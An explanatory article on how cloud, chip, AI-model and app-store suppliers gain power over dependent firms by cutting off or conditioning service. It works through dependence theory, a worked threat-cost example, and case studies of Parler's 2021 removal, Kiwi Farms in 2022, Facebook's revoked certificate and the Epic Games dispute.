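# When cloud, app-store and compute suppliers cut off or pressure those who depend on them

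## How a supplier of infrastructure gains power over those who depend on it

Few companies that offer software to the public own everything the software runs on. A firm with a chatbot or a social app usually rents servers from a cloud company, which uses another company's chips in its data centres. The firm may also license its AI model from a developer, and it reaches phone users through a store run by Apple or Google. Each of these suppliers can stop supplying, as Apple, Google and Amazon did to the social network Parler in 2021. A supplier can also refuse certain terms rather than refuse to supply, as in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic over military use of Anthropic's models. A supplier in this position is a gatekeeper, and the firms, public bodies and developers whose services depend on it are downstream actors.

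How much power a supplier gains from being able to refuse service depends on how badly the customer needs the service and how long it would take to replace. A hosting company that turns away a small website may have little power over the owner, who may well find another host by evening. Both need and replacement time vary a great deal from one kind of supplier to the next.

### The layers under an AI product

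| Layer | Main suppliers | How a supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs most AI chips; TSMC of Taiwan makes them, on machines from ASML of the Netherlands | Declines or delays orders; chips already delivered keep working |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller GPU clouds | Suspends an account, ends a contract or withholds new capacity |
| Model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others; several Chinese developers publish their weights | Revokes access to a hosted model; cannot recall weights that a user has downloaded |
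| App store | Apple and Google | Rejects an app or its updates, or removes it; installed copies usually keep running |
| User | Consumers, companies, public bodies | Leaves, or buys elsewhere |

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration at most of these layers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's market share, multiplied by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of the leading AI models scored about 1,150 in July 2026, and cloud infrastructure scored 1,410, even though three firms hold 63 percent of it. Concentration is much higher further up the supply chain. Three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (4,174), TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins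 memory to processor (8,100), and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Akimitsu also explains why the danger of a chokepoint is losing an input rather than paying more for it. If an input accounts for one thousandth of a product's cost, doubling the input's price raises that cost by only a tenth of a percent. But if the input stops arriving, the product can't be made. Gallium, a metal used in chips, is such an input, and China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply.

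The layers are roles, and one company can fill several of them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were the best-connected firms. In a ranking of how far upstream organisations sit as suppliers, TSMC came top, while US federal agencies and the US military were near the bottom, alongside Uber and Salesforce. The American state is therefore mostly a customer in the AI market, though whether that makes it weak is disputed.

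### Cut-offs, threats, rationing and conditions

People often use the term "cut-off" for four different acts by a supplier. In the strict sense, a cut-off is the withdrawal of a service. It may come with no demand, since a company may simply want to be rid of a customer. A threat is a warning of withdrawal meant to change what the customer does, and if the customer complies, the service never stops. Rationing occurs when a supplier has more orders than it can fill. A buyer who goes without may suspect punishment, but the supplier can always cite the shortage. A condition on use lets the service continue within limits, typically through a usage policy that prohibits certain uses. The supplier doesn't need to make a threat because the contract already provides for termination.

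A supplier can move from one of these acts to another. China put gallium exports under a licensing system in 2023, which let it decide case by case who received the metal. In 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. Strictly, coercion means making someone do what they would otherwise refuse, so only threats and conditions are coercive, although cutting off one customer may well frighten the others.

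### Dependence between two parties

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson treated power as a property of a relation and objected to calling a person or group "powerful" without saying over whom. B depends on A more the more B has invested in goals that A controls, and less the more easily B can reach those goals elsewhere. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A (P<sub>ab</sub> = D<sub>ba</sub>). The same holds in the other direction, so two parties can have a great deal of power over each other. Microsoft and OpenAI come close to that, because OpenAI needs Microsoft's cloud capacity and Microsoft has a very large order to lose. Cen and colleagues found the two linked in all 48 months of their data, and by October 2025 OpenAI had committed to buying an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

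Emerson derived four ways in which a lopsided relation can move back towards balance. For a company that depends on one cloud supplier they would look roughly like this:

- It gives up the feature or market for which it needs the supplier.
- It lines up a second supplier.
- It makes itself more valuable to the supplier, for example as a large or prestigious account.
- It joins with other customers, so that the supplier can no longer replace one with another.

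He distinguished these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its own values until meeting the demand no longer hurts. A developer does this when it adopts a store's content rules as its own editorial line. It feels less pressure, but it depends on the store as much as before and is no better able to refuse the next demand.

### Position in a network

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised Interdependence* (2019) looks at whole networks rather than the pairs in Emerson's theory. Farrell and Newman observe that networks tend to grow around a few hubs. Firms join the network that others already use because it is cheaper and more useful, so the hub becomes hard to avoid. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries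 by 2016. Banks built SWIFT to cut costs, and partly to avoid depending on a rival system from a single American bank. Governments later found that they could use it against their adversaries.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state with authority over a hub can gain two powers. The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to shut others out of the network. The "panopticon effect" is the ability to collect information from what passes through the hub, and is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where one observer can watch everybody. A state may have one without the other. It needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that allow it to give the order. With its allies, the United States had both effects in bank messaging. In internet communications, they argued in 2019, it could oblige American companies to hand over information but had no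 domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut off.

Their theory is about states, but the definition in Drezner's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) covers any "actor" that exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, including a company. Cloud companies have some of the informational advantage. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, concluded that a provider's billing records and basic data on hardware use are probably enough to work out whether a customer is training a large model or only running one, and how much compute it has used. The provider cannot tell what data went into the training unless it gets access to the customer's code and files. But knowing that a large training run is under way may be enough for a provider to decide when to make a demand.

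### What a threat is worth: an illustration

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates dependence more precisely. Its logic comes from *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025), which models a target that complies only if complying leaves it no worse off than its outside option, the best it can do if the relationship ends.

Let L be what the target loses per day without the service, T the number of days it needs to switch suppliers, and S the one-off cost of switching. A cut-off then costs the target L × T + S. The gatekeeper may be bluffing, so the target multiplies that sum by p, the chance that the gatekeeper carries out the threat. The target gives in when the demand would cost less than p × (L × T + S).

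Suppose a company loses $200,000 a day when its service is down, and meeting its supplier's demand would cost it $4 million. The company estimates a 40 percent chance of being cut off.

| | No backup supplier | Backup ready |
|---|---|---|
| Switching time (T) | 60 days | 2 days |
| Daily losses until service returns (L × T) | $12 million | $0.4 million |
| Cost of moving (S) | $3 million | $0.5 million |
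| Total cost of a cut-off | $15 million | $0.9 million |
| Total × 40 percent | $6 million | $0.36 million |
| Response to the $4 million demand | Gives in | Refuses |

With the backup in place, the company would refuse even if it were certain of being cut off, since $0.9 million is still less than $4 million. The calculation does not include the gatekeeper's market share. A gatekeeper with 70 percent of the market could fail to sway a customer that has a second supplier ready, while one with 15 percent could succeed with a customer that has spent years building on its tools. Share matters when it lengthens T, for instance because the remaining suppliers have no spare capacity. This is the case in advanced packaging and lithography, so the index numbers are a fair warning there but a poor guide to any one cloud customer's position.

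Many firms rely on one supplier because a backup is worth its cost only if threats are frequent, and most companies never expect one. Suppose the backup costs $1 million a year to maintain. Each time a threat comes, it saves the company about $3.6 million, the difference between the $4 million concession and an expected loss of $0.36 million. The backup then pays for itself only if threats come more often than about once every three and a half years.

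The chance p depends mainly on how much a cut-off would hurt the gatekeeper. Frieden (2026) argues in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* that sanctions also hurt people in the country that imposes them, so the target will believe the threat only if the government can withstand domestic complaints. Similarly, a company that cuts off a customer loses revenue and may face a lawsuit it could lose, and its other customers may start looking for a second supplier. If it owns part of the customer, it also damages its own investment. Cen and colleagues found that Google was both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it in most of the months they studied, which ought to make a threat from Google less believable than one from a supplier with no stake. In the example, the company without a backup stops giving in once p falls below about 27 percent.

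The arithmetic leaves out several risks. Users who leave during an outage may never return, so losses can continue after service resumes. A start-up with a month's cash cannot survive if switching takes two months. Giving in to one demand may invite another. The two days in the right-hand column apply only if the second supplier does not refuse as well, which is a poor assumption when the whole industry is reacting to the same scandal or government order.

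### Four claims about which layer decides

Writers on AI disagree about where power lies in this chain, and their claims imply different outcomes when a supplier refuses to supply.

The argument that suppliers gain power over their customers is best developed for compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects that an owner can withhold, large clusters of them are hard to hide, computing power is easy to measure, and very few companies can make the hardware. A second 2024 paper, by Heim and colleagues, adds that cloud providers could enforce rules by restricting access for customers who break them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in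 May 2025. If this argument is right, we would expect AI developers to yield to their compute suppliers, and those who lose capacity to need months to replace it. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* disputes a broader version of the argument, that chips, cloud and frontier models give the United States a lead it can lock in. Both 2024 papers also focus on how compute could serve public policy, and a cloud company may not be able to use its control over compute for its own ends as effectively as a regulator could use it for public ones.

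A second claim is that a supplier's power comes mainly from controlling how products reach customers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the parties to AI supply chains, places user-facing firms at the boundary between AI systems and the public, where they heavily influence how people encounter a model. An app store stands at the same boundary. A developer can rent other servers but cannot move its customers to another brand of phone. If this claim is right, removal from a store should do lasting damage even if the developer's servers keep running, and large developers should comply with store rules about as readily as small ones. The evidence for the claim comes more from the history of app stores than from writing about AI.

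Those who argue that model developers hold this power start with hosted models, which the developer can switch off or restrict at will. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* notes that developers can lock in customers by bundling tools and deployment services with a model. Those customers are then likely to accept usage policies they dislike, because nothing else is as good. Open-weight models complicate this argument. In *Sovereignty by Download*, Rohozinski points to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download free of charge and that briefly led a ranking of open-weight models in April 2026. Akimitsu found that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, no provider had as much as a fifth of usage in July 2026 and Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of activity. These figures probably overstate how easily customers in general can switch,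 since people who use a routing service have already arranged to do so.

The fourth claim is that the state stands above all three. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, trace a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across many economic relationships, which no single supplier can match. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* argues that governments will not tolerate private autonomy in technology this close to military power, and will in effect capture the firms. The essayist okhodjaev describes an example in *The Access List*. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. The order suggests that export control law now lets Washington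 shut others out of AI models, a power Farrell and Newman thought it lacked over the internet. If the fourth claim is right, firms at every layer can be expected to give way once a government with jurisdiction insists, unless courts, legislatures or the government's own need for the product hold it back.

These claims partly overlap. When a government acts through a cloud company, it uses compute as its instrument, and an observer who looks only at the company will attribute the decision to the wrong party. Telling the claims apart requires knowing, for each episode, who made the decision, exactly what the supplier withheld, how quickly the target restored its service, and what kept the supplier from going further.

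### The threats that leave no record

The public record of such episodes is badly skewed. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) points out that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they begin. Most successful coercion should therefore end at the threat. Scholars who count only the sanctions that governments imposed see mostly failures, and will conclude that sanctions seldom work.

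This applies even more to companies, because a firm that has given in to its supplier rarely wants to publicize it, and its contract may forbid disclosure. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents omit private deals, and about 80 percent of the relationships in their data appear in only one document, so the evidence for even publicly reported ties is often thin.

The skew also affects the evidence on switching times. In the calculation above, the company with a backup defies the threat and the company without one gives in. If the gatekeeper then carries out the threat, only the first company is visibly cut off, and it recovers in two days. Public cases will therefore include too many targets with good alternatives and make suppliers look weaker than they are. Cut-offs that come without warning or any demand are less subject to this bias, since the target had no chance to concede.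 Evidence of quiet concessions comes mostly from contracts, court filings and leaked correspondence, and tends to surface only when the parties later fall out.

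## The removal of Parler by Apple, Google and Amazon in 2021

The cut-off of the social network Parler left an unusually full public record. Apple's threat to remove the app leaked on the day Parler received it, Parler took Amazon to court, and Apple, Google and Amazon later answered written questions from two members of Congress. Parler had opened in 2018 as a conservative alternative to Twitter and preferred to remove as few posts as possible. It rented its servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and by its own count had 15 million accounts in January 2021. Over three days that month, Google and then Apple removed Parler from their app stores, and AWS then stopped hosting it.

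### From the Capitol riot to the shutdown

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump who wanted to overturn his election defeat stormed the US Capitol. Apple wrote to Parler on the morning of 8 January. In the letter, which BuzzFeed News (2021) published in full, Apple cited complaints that people had used the app to plan the attack. Apple said it would remove the app unless, within 24 hours, Parler removed all objectionable content and submitted a new version with a written plan for better moderation. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, publicly replied that the company would not cave to "politically motivated companies".

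Google issued its own warning a few hours after Apple's. Less than a day later, it said in a statement carried by NDTV that it was suspending Parler's Play Store listing until the company dealt with an "ongoing and urgent public safety threat". Twitter banned Trump the same day, and many users joined Parler because of a rumour that he would move there. Parler (2021) said in a court brief that the surge took its service down for seven hours and left a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

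On Saturday 9 January Apple judged Parler's answer insufficient and removed the app. AWS emailed Parler that day to say it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday. In the email, which AWS attached to its *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021), AWS said it had reported 98 violent posts to Parler over several weeks. It also dismissed as unworkable Parler's new plan to have volunteers find and remove such posts. AWS cut the service during the night of 10 January, which took Parler offline.

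Apple had threatened Parler with removal unless it met a demand, which Parler could have done. AWS's action was a cut-off in the strict sense, because its email set no condition for keeping the service, and Parler's lawyers said that AWS staff confirmed by phone that nothing would change the decision. Google's action fell between the two, since it acted almost at once but said from the start that Parler could return.

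Parler stayed online after the app stores removed it. Apple (2021) pointed out in its letter to Congress that people who had already installed the app could still use it, and that iPhone owners could reach Parler's website in a browser. The store removals deprived Parler of new users at a time when, by its own figures, installations had jumped 355 percent. Google's suspension also blocked purchases inside the app. AWS's suspension took the app and the website offline for existing users too from 11 January, because both ran on the same servers.

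### The order of 21 January 2021

Parler sued on the morning of 11 January and asked the federal court in Seattle to make AWS restore its service during the case. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused ten days later in the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021). To get an injunction, Parler had to show that it would probably win the case, that without the injunction it would suffer harm that money could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favoured granting it. Parler did not invoke the constitutional right to free speech, which binds governments and not private companies.

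Parler's antitrust claim concerned Twitter, not Apple or Google. Parler argued that AWS had shut it down to protect Twitter, a much larger customer, in violation of the Sherman Act's ban on agreements in restraint of trade. Parler had no evidence of such an agreement, and an AWS executive swore that, to their knowledge, AWS and Twitter had never discussed Parler. Parler also complained that AWS tolerated similar posts on Twitter. Judge Rothstein answered that AWS could not have suspended those posts because it did not yet host Twitter's feed. The two companies had announced a contract for that only in December 2020.

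Parler claimed that AWS broke their contract by giving it too little notice. Under clause 7.2(b)(i), either side could terminate for a material breach only if the other had left the breach uncured for 30 days after notice, and AWS had given Parler little more than one day. But clause 7.2(b)(ii) let AWS terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend, and section 6 gave it that right against any customer in breach of the agreement. Parler did not deny that its users' posts broke AWS's acceptable use policy, so it was in breach.

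Parler also argued that AWS had terminated its account and only called it a suspension. It pointed to AWS's offer to help move its data elsewhere, which makes little sense if the customer is coming back. Rothstein held that the difference did not matter because the contract allowed either step on the same grounds. The 30-day period therefore gives other customers on those terms very little protection once a breach is undisputed. *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, is by two lawyers, one of whom thought this unfair but conceded that hosting agreements are notoriously one-sided.

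Parler's last claim was that AWS had wrongfully interfered with its business relationships. Under Washington law, such a claim requires an improper purpose or improper means, and a company that exercises its legal rights in good faith does not meet that requirement. Rothstein found that Parler had offered only speculation that AWS acted improperly in either way.

Rothstein also considered harm, although she did not have to. Parler said it faced "extinction", and she accepted that the threat of being driven out of business can count as irreparable harm, but she did not find such harm likely in this case. She noted Parler's admission that damages could compensate for much of the loss. She also rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host incendiary posts so soon after the riot.

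The order did not decide Parler's claims, and no federal judge later did. On 2 March 2021 Parler dropped the suit without prejudice, which left it free to sue again, and filed different claims in a Washington state court. Law Street Media reported that Amazon moved the new case to federal court the next day. Rothstein later sent it back to King County Superior Court, according to The Chronicle. It is unclear how that court resolved the case.

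### How long each layer took to replace

Parler had hoped to find another host quickly, but it told the court that publicity around the break with AWS had driven away current and potential partners. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*, Matze also said the site had depended heavily on Amazon's engineering, so moving it required more than copying files to another company's machines.

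The website reappeared on Monday 18 January with only a message from Matze. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Parler partially reappears with support from Russian technology firm* (2021), traced the site's internet address to DDoS-Guard, a Russian-owned company that protects websites from attack. The network itself reopened on 15 February on servers run by SkySilk, a company based outside Los Angeles. By then Parler's board had fired Matze. WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* described a site that was very slow, accepted no new users and did not seem to work on phones. Users got their old accounts back but apparently not their old posts, according to The Space Coast Rocket's *Parler is back online; here's how*.

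To return to the app stores, Parler had to satisfy the companies that had removed it. Matze had promised in January not to give in, but by April he was gone and Parler had changed both the app and its moderation practices. Apple approved the new version on 14 April, and the app returned in mid-May. *Parler returns to Apple App Store with some content excluded* (Lyons, 2021) reported that Parler kept some content out of the iPhone app but left it on the website and in the Android version. Apple's control of its store therefore limited what the iPhone app showed, but Parler still hosted at least some of the content Apple would not allow.

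Google took much longer to reinstate Parler. In April 2021 Google (2021) told Congress that Parler had so far declined to comply with its policies. Google reinstated the app on 2 September 2022, after Parler let users block and report one another and began monitoring posts for violent speech, as Axios' *Google brings Parler back to Google Play Store* (2022) reported. Parler (2022) complained that the approval had taken months rather than days. In the meantime, Android owners could install the app from Parler's website, which iPhone owners could not do.

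| Layer | Lost | Restored | Time without it | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Night of 10–11 January 2021 | 15 February 2021 | 35 days | Nothing for a week, then a single page |
| Apple's App Store | 9 January 2021 | Mid-May 2021 | About 18 weeks | Installed apps and the website, whenever the servers were up |
| Google's Play Store | 8 January 2021 | 2 September 2022 | Almost 20 months | The same, plus direct downloads |

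Losing its host hurt Parler far more per day than losing the app stores, but Parler recovered from it soonest. It needed only one willing host to reopen, and could do so without Amazon's approval. Parler had to bargain with Apple because there was no other App Store. The number of months Parler was off Google Play overstates the damage, because users could still download the app directly and Parler didn't meet Google's terms for part of that time.

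The new rules seem to have changed what people posted. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that after Parler tightened its guidelines, every measure of toxic language in its analysis fell, as did links to conspiracy and pseudoscience news, but links to questionable sources rose. Some of Parler's users had moved to other networks, so the new rules may not be the only cause of the improvements.

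Few people were still downloading the app by the time both stores carried it again. Statista's *Leading markets for political microblogging platform Parler in September 2022* puts US downloads from Google Play at about 2,850 in all of December 2022. In January 2021 Parler had claimed a million downloads a day. It ceased operations in April 2023. Its removal from the stores was not the only cause, since Parler had also spent five weeks offline while its users moved elsewhere.

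### Where Parler's users went

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) measured that migration using two panels of Americans whom the research company Nielsen pays to let it track their internet use, with 76,677 people on desktop computers and 36,028 on phones. "Fringe" here means networks such as Gab, Rumble, Telegram and 4chan, which have looser moderation and attract people with extreme views.

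A simple count of visits before and after the shutdown would mislead, because the riot itself drew people to such sites. The researchers therefore compared two groups. One had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020. The other had spent more than three minutes on other fringe networks that month and less than three on Parler. After matching the groups on demographics and earlier activity, they had 400 desktop users and 596 phone users. They then estimated

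Y<sub>it</sub> = γP<sub>t</sub> + λT<sub>i</sub> + δP<sub>t</sub>T<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

Y indicates whether person i visited a given set of sites on day t. P is 1 after the shutdown and 0 before it, T is 1 for Parler users and 0 for the comparison group, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain. The quantity of interest is δ, the change among Parler users minus the change in the comparison group.

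| Effect on the chance of a visit on any given day | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe networks | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe networks, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

Parler's users had replaced it with its competitors, and the study detected no reduction in the audience for this kind of material as a result of the shutdown. The same findings were very bad for Parler as a business, because its users had good substitutes for it while it had none for its suppliers.

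The result depends on the assumption that, without the shutdown, both groups would have changed in the same way after 6 January. Their parallel movement in December supports this, but the riot may have stirred up Parler's users more than Gab's. A small problem is that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues treat Parler as offline until 25 February, while the press reported that it reopened for existing users on the 15th. Visits in those ten days would hide some of any real drop. The study also counts visits, so it cannot show whether people did more or less harm on the new sites.

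### Kiwi Farms, 2022

Parler took longer to come back online after losing its only host than the forum Kiwi Farms did after losing a series of suppliers. Kiwi Farms members are notorious for harassing people, including transgender and autistic people, and several companies had dropped the forum over the years to little effect. Its domain registrar ended service in 2021 but gave the forum 14 days to find another, and the site stayed up.

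*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) examines the much larger effort of 2022. On 22 August, a Canadian trans activist whom the forum's members had harassed launched a campaign to make Cloudflare drop it. Cloudflare protects websites from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it fails, and a site with many enemies can hardly stay online without such protection. The company at first said it would rather act on a court order than on popular opinion, but on 3 September it dropped the forum, citing an immediate threat to human life and a legal process too slow to deal with it.

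Kiwi Farms turned to DDoS-Guard, the firm behind Parler's single page, but the firm dropped the forum two days later. Another protection company, DiamWall, stopped serving it on 15 September. The forum was completely down from 19 to 26 September and again from 23 to 29 October, after a major network operator, Zayo, blocked it. Other big operators also refused at times to carry its traffic.

Vu and colleagues had a complete copy of the forum's 10.1 million posts, along with its Telegram messages and estimates of its web traffic. Using data from July to December 2022, they compared the days before and after 3 September. Posts, threads, active users and visits all fell by about half. Activity on a rival forum did not change significantly, so the drop was probably not part of a general decline. Members gathered on Telegram during the outages and mostly returned when the forum came back online.

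About half of the core members, the 9 percent of users who had written 80 percent of the posts, stayed. About 87 percent of casual users left, but that figure probably overstates the effect because its baseline appears to include everyone who had posted since 2013, and many of them must have left long before the campaign. The campaign also brought in nearly 1,500 newcomers, whose posts were more toxic than those of established members for the first few weeks.

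The owner of Kiwi Farms got the forum running again by building protection against attacks from open-source software, moving the site to a hosting company he had founded, and finding network operators willing to carry it. The first stable return came 24 days after Cloudflare withdrew, and the second came after 57. Parler, with far more money and users at stake, needed 35 days to find one host. The difference is mainly that Kiwi Farms' owner had long maintained the forum's software himself and could restore it from his own copies, whereas Parler had built its service around Amazon's.

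One supplier, a Greek issuer of security certificates called Harica, did hold back. In May 2023 it announced that it would revoke the certificates of Kiwi Farms' dark-web site, but it postponed the decision the next day, after someone pointed out that only two organisations in the world issue certificates for such sites. Harica's refusal would have had more effect because it had so little competition, and that seems to have made it more reluctant to refuse.

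Vu and colleagues doubt that a government could do better, because an agency that had to win a court order against each supplier in turn would need months to do what the companies did in hours. They still think a takedown should be based on predictable law and decided by a neutral judge, rather than simply being a response to public pressure.

### Enforcement of terms, or concerted power

Each of Parler's three suppliers told Congress that it had applied a general rule. Apple said that in 2020 it rejected about 30,000 apps under the guidelines it cited against Parler, and that most of them eventually met its terms. Google had warned or removed nearly 1,500 apps in a year under its policy on user posts. AWS had acted against content or resources in about 75 accounts in 2020. Parler admitted to the backlog of 26,000 posts, but said it had cut this to about 1,000 by the time AWS cut it off.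 On this view, Parler lost its suppliers because it would not comply when warned, as other developers routinely do.

Critics respond that the companies began enforcing their rules when the news made it convenient. According to Parler's brief, AWS assured the company in mid-December that it was "definitely in this journey with" Parler on abuse reports, and on 6 January told it to consider a complaint resolved. AWS also told Congress that it tries to disable only the resource that holds the offending content, but with Parler it disabled everything the public could see. One of the lawyers on Eric Goldman's blog doubted that AWS treats its customers alike and attributed the decision to current events and public relations.

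Goldman, the other lawyer, replied that the riot had changed AWS's own risks, because Parler's users might be conspiring to commit federal crimes and the law that protects internet companies from liability for what users post does not cover federal prosecutions. That is a fair explanation of the timing, but it also implies that AWS acted when it did more because of its own legal risk than because of the 98 posts, most of which it had tolerated for weeks.

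Senator Mike Lee and Representative Ken Buck raised the charge of collusion. In *Sen. Lee, Rep. Buck Question Big Tech CEOs on Actions Against Parler* (2021), a release from Lee's office, they said that three removals in three days, with so little procedure, created "the appearance of close coordination". They also said that nobody had accused Parler of breaking the law. All three companies denied coordinating, and AWS denied any contact with the other two before it acted.

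These denials come from the accused, and Rothstein did not test them in her order because the antitrust claim before her was about Twitter. But the companies did not need to confer, since Apple's letter was public within hours and Google and Amazon could follow Apple's actions in the news. Their reaction to the same shocking event and Apple's published ultimatum are enough to explain the sequence. Lee and Buck offered no evidence of contact beyond the timing and the lack of procedure.

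The objection to unaccountable power holds even if the companies did not collude, because a customer is just as thoroughly cut off when its suppliers all react separately to the same news. At Apple and AWS, employees made the decision, and Parler could appeal only to other employees or to the same team. Goldman replies that relying on a single supplier for a critical service is always risky, and that Parler chose to do it. That is good advice about hosting, although a second host might well have backed out too in January 2021. It does not help with the iPhone, because developers had no other app store to use.

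## How app stores remove apps and developers, for themselves and for governments

Parler's app kept running on people's phones after Apple and Google removed it from their stores, because removal stops only new downloads. The stores have other powers, such as blocking everything a developer publishes and disabling software people have already installed. Apple and Google have used some of these powers in their own disputes, and governments have pressed both companies to use them against apps officials disliked.

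### What each lever stops

To publish an iPhone app, a developer needs an account with Apple and must pass its review. The account costs $99 a year and includes tools for testing and publishing apps, and services such as push notifications. Joshua Aaron, a programmer in Texas, went through review in early 2025 with ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of agents from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). He later sued federal officials over the app's removal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group and his co-counsel, describes the review in its *Amended Complaint* (2026). Apple first rejected the app, then questioned Aaron in messages and video calls, some of which included its lawyers. It approved ICEBlock after about five weeks.

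Apple reviews updates as well as new apps. If it rejects one, the old version stays in the store, but the developer can't release fixes or new features until Apple approves an update. Outsiders seldom hear about rejected updates, so rejecting them is a convenient way to apply pressure.

Delisting an app, or removing it from the store, stops new downloads and also affects existing users and the developer's income. In a letter to Aaron on 2 October 2025, Apple warned that people who deleted ICEBlock from their phones could not download it again or restore it from a backup. Delisting also ends in-app purchases and cancels automatically renewing subscriptions, so a developer who depends on subscriptions loses that income at once. Users of a delisted app receive no security fixes, so the app gets worse over time. Aaron and many other ICEBlock users lost the app when they replaced their phones.

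Closing a developer's account affects every app published through it. Aaron had submitted ICEBlock through the account of his company, ALL U Chart, which was also developing a health-tracking app. Apple removed only ICEBlock, but if it had closed the account, the company could not have released the health app on the iPhone either.

A signing certificate is a digital credential that shows who vouches for a piece of software, and an iPhone won't open an app without a valid signature. Apple signs the copies that people download from the App Store, so they keep working if the developer's own certificate lapses. But under Apple's enterprise programme, a company uses its own certificate to sign the apps it makes for its employees, and installs them without using the store. The phone checks with Apple whether that certificate is still valid, and won't open the app if Apple has revoked it.

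Apple and Google can also disable or delete an installed app remotely. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, confirmed in 2008 that the iPhone had such a mechanism, and in 2010 Google used its own to delete two apps from Android phones. Both companies present this ability as a defence against malicious software.

| Lever | New downloads | Copies already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an update | Continue, in the old version | Keep running without the update |
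| Delisting an app | Stop | Keep running, without updates or in-app purchases |
| Closing a developer account | Stop for every app on the account | Usually keep running, but services tied to the account may fail |
| Revoking an enterprise certificate | Stop | Stop opening |
| Remote disabling | Stop | Stop working or disappear |

These measures are weaker on Android, because owners can install apps from outside Google Play, as they could with Parler. Developers sign their apps with keys they create themselves, so Google has no certificate to revoke. Delisting from Google Play still hurts developers, because many people never install anything from outside it and the phone warns those who try. In August 2025 Google announced that certified Android phones would require apps to come from developers who had registered their identity with Google, starting in four countries in September 2026. It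 later promised experienced users a way around the rule. Registration could give Google some control over apps it doesn't distribute.

Apple allows no comparable route on iPhones in the United States. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, has required Apple to allow other app stores since March 2024. Apple still checks every app in those stores, so European developers who use them continue to depend on Apple.

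### Facebook's certificate, 2019

Apple revoked Facebook's enterprise certificate on 30 January 2019. The day before, the news site TechCrunch had revealed that Facebook was paying people, some of them teenagers, up to $20 a month to install a "research" app that could monitor nearly everything they did on their phones. Facebook had distributed the app with the certificate, which Apple's terms reserved for software used by a company's own staff.

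Apple revoked the certificate, which disabled the research app and the other iPhone apps Facebook had signed with it, including test versions of Instagram and Messenger and the apps employees used to check shuttle buses and lunch menus. The public versions of Facebook's apps, which carried Apple's signature, were unaffected. Apple restored the certificate the next day. It also briefly revoked Google's certificate over a similar app.

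Facebook had clearly broken the terms, and Apple, which advertises its phones as private, had a commercial interest in being seen to enforce them. Apple could also hurt Facebook with little harm to itself by revoking the certificate, which disrupted work inside Facebook but did not affect Apple's customers. Delisting Facebook's public apps would have angered millions of iPhone owners.

### Epic Games, 2020 to 2025

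Apple and Google's dispute with Epic Games, the maker of the online game Fortnite, was about money. Apple and Google took up to 30 percent of what players spent inside apps and required developers to use the stores' own payment systems. On 13 August 2020 Epic deliberately broke those rules by adding its own payment option to Fortnite. Both stores removed the game within hours, and Epic, which had prepared for this, sued both companies the same day.

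Apple then announced that on 28 August it would close Epic's developer accounts and cut off Epic's access to Apple's development tools. Epic also makes the Unreal Engine, software that many other studios use to build their games, and it could not have kept the engine working on Apple devices without those tools. On 24 August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court in northern California, blocked Apple from taking these steps against the Unreal Engine, because the studios that relied on it had no part in the dispute. She refused to order Fortnite's return, because Epic had chosen to break the rules and could get the game back by removing its payment option. Apple closed the account that held Fortnite but had to leave the engine's account open.

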